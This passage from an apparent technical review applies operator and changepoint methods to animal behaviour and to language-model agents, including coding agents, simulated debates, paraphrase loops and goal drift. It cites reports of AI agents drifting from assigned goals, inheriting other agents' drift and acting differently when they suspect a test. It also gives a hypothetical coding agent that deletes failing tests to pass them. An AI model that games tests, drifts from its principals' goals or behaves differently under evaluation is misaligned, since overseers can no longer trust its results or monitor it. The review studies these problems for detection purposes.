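The chance that a dwell time exceeds $t$ is then proportional to $1/t$, so dwell times over 100 seconds are a tenth as common as those over 10 seconds. If dwell times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, those over 100 seconds would be about 1/8,000 as common as those over 10 seconds.

The law requires that

- the barriers change about as slowly as the length of the recording, or more slowly;
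- they sometimes become high enough for a single dwell time to be comparable to the whole recording;
- their variation is strong compared with the noise in the fast behaviour.

If the variation is weaker, long dwell times are rarer. In a simulated system with two regimes, the power-law exponent was $-2-T_x/(2T_s)$, where $T_x$ is the strength of the fast noise and $T_s$ is the strength of the slow variation. When $T_x = T_s$, the exponent is −2.5. If the barriers change much faster than the animal switches, the dwell times are exponentially distributed again.

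The study also tested worms with a mutation in the gene *npr-1*. Their rate of pirouettes stayed constant and their dwell times were close to exponential, which fits the theory, but the comparison with normal worms is confounded. The seven mutants crawled on food for 15 minutes after half an hour to get used to the plate, while the normal worms had just lost their food and crawled for 35 minutes. The study did not include normal worms on food, which might also have had a constant rate. Eleven zebrafish larvae provided further evidence. They repeatedly saw a moving dot and gradually spent more time cruising, and again only a time-varying model reproduced the longest dwell times.

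Some researchers have proposed that animals evolved movements with a $t^{-2}$ distribution because such movements make searching efficient. The study shows that slow adaptation can produce the same distribution as a by-product, so the exponent is poor evidence of an objective. The exponent also doesn't prove that the dynamics change over time, because pooling records from individuals with different but constant switching rates can produce the same distribution.

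### Alarms for a change in the rule

One way to detect a change soon after it happens is to fit a model to past data and monitor its errors. *Online Changepoint Detection via Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Khamesi, Adams and colleagues, 2024) flags a change when the data differ significantly from a DMD reconstruction. To avoid reacting to every large error, a detector can add up deviations over time (a *CUSUM* test) or average them with more weight on recent ones. *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers* (2026) uses both methods to decide when a Koopman model needs new measurements.

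The later CHASM method, by largely the same researchers, tracks eigenvalues instead. It updates a DMD matrix with each sample and matches the largest eigenvalues to the previous ones, because software may list them in a different order each time. It raises an alarm when the eigenvalues keep moving in a consistent direction. *Transfer-Operator-Based Change Detection with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Rajput, 2026) counts transitions between cells in each window, computes the long-run distribution they imply, and compares it with a baseline.

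These alarms detect different changes:

| Change | Long-run distribution | Eigenvalues | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's target moves from 3 to 8 | shifts | same | larger |
| a patrol of three rooms reverses direction | same | same | larger |
| an agent in gusty wind starts to spiral towards its target instead of heading straight for it | can stay the same | change | larger |
| the gusts get stronger | spreads out | same | larger |

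The first row matters most for finding goals. The agent halves its distance to the target at each step both before and after the target moves, so a fit that includes a constant has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 both times. An alarm based on eigenvalues may react briefly while its data include both targets, but the eigenvalues don't show that the target has moved. Prediction errors increase in every row, so they are good for detecting a change but poor for identifying what changed.

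Khamesi and colleagues compared CHASM with six other methods. The $F_1$ score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes found, and a perfect method scores 1.

| Data | CHASM | One-step prediction error (Tian and Safikhani) | DMD reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated, normal noise | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| simulated, occasional very large noise | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
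| movement sensors worn by people | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

CHASM did best on most of the data sets. On the movement-sensor data, which are the closest to a record of an agent's behaviour, it came second and all the scores were low. The scores are also optimistic, because each is the best that the method achieved over a range of settings, and choosing settings this way requires already knowing when the changes happened.

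Detecting changes also involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In simulations where the number of variables increased, CHASM without forgetting went longest without a false alarm, and its delay was only slightly longer than that of Tian and Safikhani's method. Forgetting old data led to earlier false alarms but improved results on the real data. *Change-Point Detection in Industrial Data Streams based on Online Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) compares errors in a reference window and a more recent test window. If a change is large enough to trigger the alarm, the delay is at most the length of the test window. A test window of 600 samples at ten per second, for example, can delay the alarm by up to a minute. A shorter window reduces this delay but gives more false alarms.

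Rajput proves an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm. The bound shrinks exponentially as the windows get longer but grows in proportion to the number of windows. It depends on constants that are usually unknown, so Rajput suggests setting the threshold from windows in which nothing changed. If 95% of those windows score below the threshold, an observer should still expect about ten false alarms in every 200 unchanged windows.

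### Slowing recovery as a warning

Some changes give a warning before they happen. Suppose the agent on the line closes a fraction $k$ of its distance from the target at each step, and $k$ slowly falls to zero. The eigenvalue $1-k$ approaches 1, and the agent takes longer to recover from each push:

| $k$ | Eigenvalue | Steps to recover halfway | Variance of position under constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
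| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

(The variance is in multiples of the variance of the noise added at each step.) At $k=0$ the target no longer attracts the agent, and when $k$ is negative the target repels the agent. This pattern, *critical slowing down*, can warn that an agent is about to leave one attractor for another. An observer can look for it by pushing the agent, or by checking whether the agent's natural fluctuations become larger and last longer.

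The warning appears only if the attractor weakens gradually. Replacing the policy abruptly gives no warning, nor does a random jump between two regimes whose stability hasn't changed. An eigenvalue can also move closer to 1 because a regime is becoming more stable. As the worms' runs became more stable, switches became rarer, which moves the second eigenvalue of the transition table closer to 1. The eigenfunction helps tell the two cases apart. If it has opposite signs in the two regimes, the eigenvalue describes switching between them, and a rise means that switches are becoming rarer. If it varies mainly within one regime, a rise means that recovery there is slowing.

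### What has changed?

Suppose the agent on the line used to settle at 3, with next position $(x+3)/2$, and now settles at 8, with next position $(x+8)/2$. At least three explanations fit these positions perfectly:

- **A new objective.** The agent used to want to be at 3 and now wants to be at 8.
- **A new environment.** The agent still heads for 3, but a steady wind pushes it 2.5 to the right at each step.
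- **New learning under an old objective.** The agent has always wanted the fastest charger, and has discovered that the one at 8 is faster than the one at 3.

If we have recorded the actions, we can distinguish wind from the other two explanations. In the wind, an agent with the old policy still chooses $(3-x)/2$, so at 8 it pushes left by 2.5 to stay in place. Under the other two explanations, it does nothing at 8. More generally, if the agent chooses the same actions in the same states but they lead to different results, the environment has changed.

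The online method of Zhang and colleagues can also update the two matrices of DMD with control as new actions arrive. In principle, only a change in the environment alters these matrices, but Redman's results suggest that a change in the policy can alter them too.

A change may also have no effect on the positions. An agent that notices the wind and adjusts its actions by 2.5 to cancel it still settles at 3, with the same next positions as before. Its environment and policy have both changed, but this is visible only in its actions.

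We cannot tell from the agent's actions whether its objective changed or it learned something new, because it chooses $(8-x)/2$ in both cases. We could make the charger at 3 the faster one and give the agent time to find out. The agent should then return to 3 if it wants fast charging, but stay if it wants to be at 8. We could also look at copies of the agent that never tried the charger at 8, which should still go to 3 if learning caused the change. For a trained AI system, the developers' records of changes to the reward or the policy may be better evidence than any fitted operator.

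The worms' behaviour is harder to interpret. Their plates stayed the same during the recording, so the growing preference for runs probably came from a change in the worms. They may have learned that there was no food nearby, or they may have become hungrier and valued food more. Both explanations predict longer runs, so the recordings cannot be used to tell them apart. An experiment could distinguish them by varying the worms' hunger independently of how long they have searched without finding food.

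## Applying operator methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent produces a transcript instead of a series of positions. At each turn it writes a message or calls a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file. The message and the tool's result then join its *context*, the model's input for its next turn. The rule that maps one message to the next therefore keeps changing as the transcript grows, even if the model's weights stay fixed.

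We can keep the rule for how the state changes fixed by including in the state the whole context and any files and websites the agent can reach. But the context gets longer at every turn, so no state recurs. The same happens when we add clock time to the state. An observer needs a shorter description that recurs, but a shorter description leaves out information. Suppose two coding agents have just seen the same test fail, and the user told only one of them at the start never to edit tests. The agents may act differently next even if their last few turns were identical. To distinguish them, a delay embedding would have to extend back to the instruction.

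Language models also usually pick each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities they compute. This randomness adds scatter to the residuals. Unlike with animals and most robots, an observer can measure this scatter directly by saving a context and restarting the model from it many times, as long as any files the agent edited are restored too.

### Codes for events

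The simplest way to summarise a turn is to assign it a label. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) labels each step of an agent's run, for example as "plan" or "tool result", using either fixed rules or clusters of text embeddings, and then builds a table of transitions between labels. It requires tests of how well the table fits, including whether the next label depends on more than the present one. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) builds a similar table from every tool call that agents made in ten simulated worlds. It includes only actions with at least 20 recorded visits, and re-estimates the table for each world to see how much it varies.

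*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) takes as its states 645 words that a model produced. The agent can get from any word to any other within a group of 630, and the paper concludes that there is a single long-run distribution. The other 15 words appeared once and were never used as a starting point, so the record contains no transitions out of them. The conclusion therefore assumes that the agent would leave them. A single long-run distribution doesn't rule out slow regimes, but the second eigenvalue of the transition table would reveal any.

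Codes are easy to count, but they discard content. "Edit file" covers both repairing a program and deleting the test that it fails.

### From transcript to spectrum

Embeddings keep more of the content. A *sentence encoder* is a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. With one, an analyst could fit an operator to a coding agent's transcripts as follows:

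1. Choose a time step, such as one tool call with its result.
2. Encode the text of each step as a vector, typically of 384 or 768 numbers.
3. Subtract the average vector for each task, so that differences between tasks don't dominate the fit. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, do this for topics of debate.
4. Keep only the strongest patterns in the vectors. A matrix for 384 observables has 147,456 entries, while a conversation of 20 turns supplies 19 snapshot pairs.
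5. Add a few earlier steps, and direct measurements of the environment such as the number of failing tests.
6. Fit the matrix by least squares, compute its eigenvalues, and check their residuals on runs not used in the fit, to catch spurious eigenvalues.
7. Shuffle the order of the steps and refit, to see what the method returns when there are no dynamics to find.

The last step matters because short records in many dimensions produce apparent structure by chance. Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026), in *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, fitted a linear map from prompt embeddings to response embeddings, using 220 prompts per task and reducing each embedding from 768 dimensions to 25. They then measured how strongly the map carried patterns from prompts to responses. The average strength was 0.78 for summaries and 0.69 for creative writing, compared with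 0.32 when they paired prompts and responses at random. The gap is real but unsurprising, since a summary is about the same subject as its source. The map is also applied only once, from prompt to response, so it has no attractors. Chowdhury and colleagues leave random sampling and interacting agents to future work.

An attractor in the coding agent's spectrum would be a region of similar messages that runs enter from different starting points and then stay in. This is weak evidence of a goal, because an agent stuck repeating the same failed command also has a very stable attractor. Measurements of the environment are more informative, though not conclusive. If the number of failing tests goes 16, 8, 4, 2, the fit gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 and a resting point at zero, whether the agent is repairing the program or deleting the tests.

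Most published fits to text have a different purpose. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) applies extended DMD to sequences of token embeddings and classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe from the residuals. In its formal setup, each embedding depends only on the current token, so "not" has the same vector wherever it appears, and one embedding cannot determine the next. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) uses dynamical prediction to detect false statements. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) follow a model's internal activations from layer to layer, which describes how it processes one input rather than how it behaves over time.

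### A spectrum for simulated debates

The most developed proposal for agents, Khan and Dey's *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026), is a method for predicting whether a group debating a question will agree, how many rounds this will take and which disagreement will last longest. Khan and Dey tested the method only on simulated agents, not on language models.

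Each simulated agent holds a vector that stands for the embedding of its current opinion. In each round it compares its vector with its neighbours', gives more weight to similar ones, and moves part of the way towards the weighted average. In the simplest case, two agents start at 0 and 8 and each moves halfway to their common average. They go to 2 and 6, then to 3 and 5. Their disagreement halves each round, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5. Their average stays at 4, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. If they had started at 10 and 18, they would have converged to 14 instead, so the value they agree on depends on where they start.

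For larger groups, Khan and Dey stack all the agents' vectors into one state, subtract the group's average opinion and apply extended DMD. They discard eigenvalues of size 0.985 or more, which they attribute to conserved quantities, and call the largest remaining one $\lambda_2$. From the fit and the messages they derive three "certificates":

- **A deadline.** Disagreement should fall to 5% of its starting value within $\ln 20/(-\ln|\lambda_2|)$ rounds.
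- **Factions.** The slowest pattern of disagreement divides the agents into two camps. The method reports them only if $|\lambda_2|$ is above 0.9.
- **Compression.** Agents can send shorter messages that keep only the strongest patterns.

They tested the deadline on 24 configurations with 8 to 32 agents, fitting the operator to 12 debates and checking it on 20 others. They compared it with three alternatives:

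| Method | Correlation with actual time (log scale) | Median ratio of predicted to actual time | Deadlines no shorter than the average actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman spectrum | 0.94 | 1.92 | 100% |
| exponential curve fitted to the disagreement | 0.87 | 0.89 | 42% |
| classical theory for linear averaging | 0.75 | 0.84 | 50% |
| always five rounds | none | 0.23 | 4% |

The spectrum ranked the configurations best and gave the safest deadlines. But the exponential curve, a much simpler statistic, came closer to the actual times, with a median error of 31% compared with 92% for the spectrum. Doubling the curve's predictions would make them about as cautious as the spectral ones, but Khan and Dey do not test whether that would work as well. Coverage also refers to the average debate in each configuration, so individual debates could still overrun.

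In a further simulation, 12 agents chose between four answers, and some began with a weak hint. The fit to 15 debates gave $|\lambda_2|=0.881$ and a deadline of 24 rounds. In all 60 new debates, the majority answer did not change after round 24, but it was correct in only 67% of them.

The method for finding factions was correct in all 42 runs with $|\lambda_2|$ above 0.9 and no better than chance in the other 18, where the factions had already merged. Simply clustering the agents' first-round vectors identified the original factions perfectly, but it cannot show whether those factions still matter, as the spectrum does. Compressing each message from 32 numbers to eight preserved the final opinion almost exactly. This result is little evidence about operators, because the patterns used for compression come from the first-round messages and not from the fitted matrix.

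The eigenvalue cutoff of 0.985 makes the deadline less certain than the name "certificate" suggests. A deadlocked group with an eigenvalue of 0.99 would need about 300 rounds to converge, but the method discards that eigenvalue because it is above the cutoff. If the next eigenvalue is 0.88, the deadline is 24 rounds. In one simulation, agents favoured like-minded neighbours so strongly that no debate converged within 200 rounds, yet the estimated eigenvalue was 0.983, which gives a deadline of 175. Khan and Dey acknowledge that the method should not set a deadline when the estimate is so close to the cutoff.

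The other is the constant $C$ in their proof, which assumes that after $t$ rounds disagreement is at most $C|\lambda_2|^t$ times its starting value. They set $C=1$ and call this the worst case, but it is the most favourable value, because the assumption requires $C$ to be at least 1 at $t=0$. A group whose disagreement grows before it shrinks needs a larger $C$.

Real debates may also be harder to predict. The simulated agents only average existing opinions, whereas a language model can point out an error that no agent had mentioned and change every other agent's opinion in one round. A dictionary of linear observables did as well in the simulations as one that also included nonlinear functions, which suggests the simulations were an easy case. About ten debates were enough to estimate $\lambda_2$ to within a few hundredths, but halving the error took about seven times as much data.

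### Loops in repeated paraphrasing

Researchers have found attractor-like behaviour in real language models without fitting operators. The clearest case is a model that repeatedly rewrites its own output, because it reads only the latest text, so that text is the whole state. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two wordings.

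Wang and colleagues measured this alternation by comparing each text, letter by letter, with the one two steps earlier, where a score of 1 means the two are identical. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. The alternation persisted when they changed the prompt and even when they switched between models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round barely weakened it, while swapping words weakened it more. The setup is partly responsible, because each round kept the most probable of ten candidates, and choosing a candidate at random reduced the alternation. When the new text had to differ from both of the previous two, the models settled into a cycle of three.

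A text that stops changing also scores 1, so the score alone cannot distinguish a fixed wording from a two-step cycle. A spectrum could, because only the cycle has an eigenvalue near −1. But Wang and colleagues' tables of distances between every pair of texts already show the alternation, so the main gain would be from the decaying eigenvalues, which would show how quickly the model settles. No published study appears to have tested this.

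The choice of observable could also hide the cycle. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) tracked the embeddings of repeatedly paraphrased text and found that they converged to one region without oscillating, while those of repeatedly negated text never settled. The two studies used different setups, but their paraphrasing results are compatible. A sentence encoder places two wordings of the same sentence close together because they mean nearly the same thing, so an operator fitted to those embeddings could miss the eigenvalue −1.

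Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a stretch of similar texts within a run. This is weaker than the definition in dynamical systems, because it doesn't require nearby starting points to lead to the attractor. Tacheny also doesn't claim that embeddings are the true state.

### Conversations between models

Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they drifted towards profuse gratitude and spiritual language, a pattern it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in seven models, using conversations of 60 messages. Four models, from four companies, reached it within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

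Another language model labelled the phase of each conversation from overlapping windows of 14 messages. A transition table built from these labels would exaggerate how long phases last, because neighbouring windows share most of their messages. Without overlap, each conversation has only four full windows and three transitions, so estimating the eigenvalues would take many more conversations.

Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn debates on controversial topics. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the conversations ended in a region of embedding space characteristic of that model. Their main score divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. This score can never fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, so the scores above 1 that they note for every model do not show that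 the models differ. Half of the eight reported scores are below 2. The better evidence is that repeated runs of selected debates returned to similar regions, and that the models' endpoints are separated in plots.

When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the other's region. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%. These figures compare only final messages, so they don't show whether the conversation had stopped moving. A joint operator that predicts each message from the speaker's last message and its partner's could estimate how fast each model pulls the other and where the pair would end up. Neither Ko and Geiping nor Lopez-Sola and colleagues fit one.

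Even confirming an attractor would not show that the models want to reach it. Ko and Geiping mention a simpler explanation for spiritual bliss, in which each copy slightly amplifies its partner's positive tendencies. Both this explanation and goal-seeking predict that a conversation interrupted by an unrelated question would return to the same themes, so that test would not distinguish them.

### Goal drift

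An agent with an assigned goal may gradually stop pursuing it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures this drift as departure from a neutral baseline, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents it tested drifted more when others pressured them to, and in tasks that required them to adapt over a long time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that recent agents drift much less. When told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, they resisted pressure to do otherwise. But when researchers gave them the transcript of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift.

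The size of the departure doesn't show what kind of dynamics produced it. Suppose we start copies of an agent with either 10% or 40% of the fund already in a side project, and record the share one step later:

| Behaviour | Next share from 10% | Next share from 40% | Eigenvalue | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrects the drift | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0% |
| keeps whatever it inherits | 10% | 40% | 1 | every share |
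| moves towards the side project | 25% | 40% | 0.5 | 40% |

From a start at 40%, the last two behaviours look the same. A fit to both starts separates them. This matters because an agent that keeps what it inherits needs a clean handover, while one that moves towards the side project will drift again. Most of the benefit comes from varying the start, and a simple plot would also show the difference. The spectrum becomes more useful when there are several noisy measurements. No published study appears to have estimated such a spectrum for goal drift.

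A longer context may also change the agent's response, so testers should repeat the fit at different context lengths or combine it with an alarm for changes in the rule. They also need to know which goal to measure. The recorded data may not distinguish an agent that copies the trades in its context from one that has adopted the side project as its goal.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, test trajectories may omit the regime of interest. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, as reported by cheema in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.
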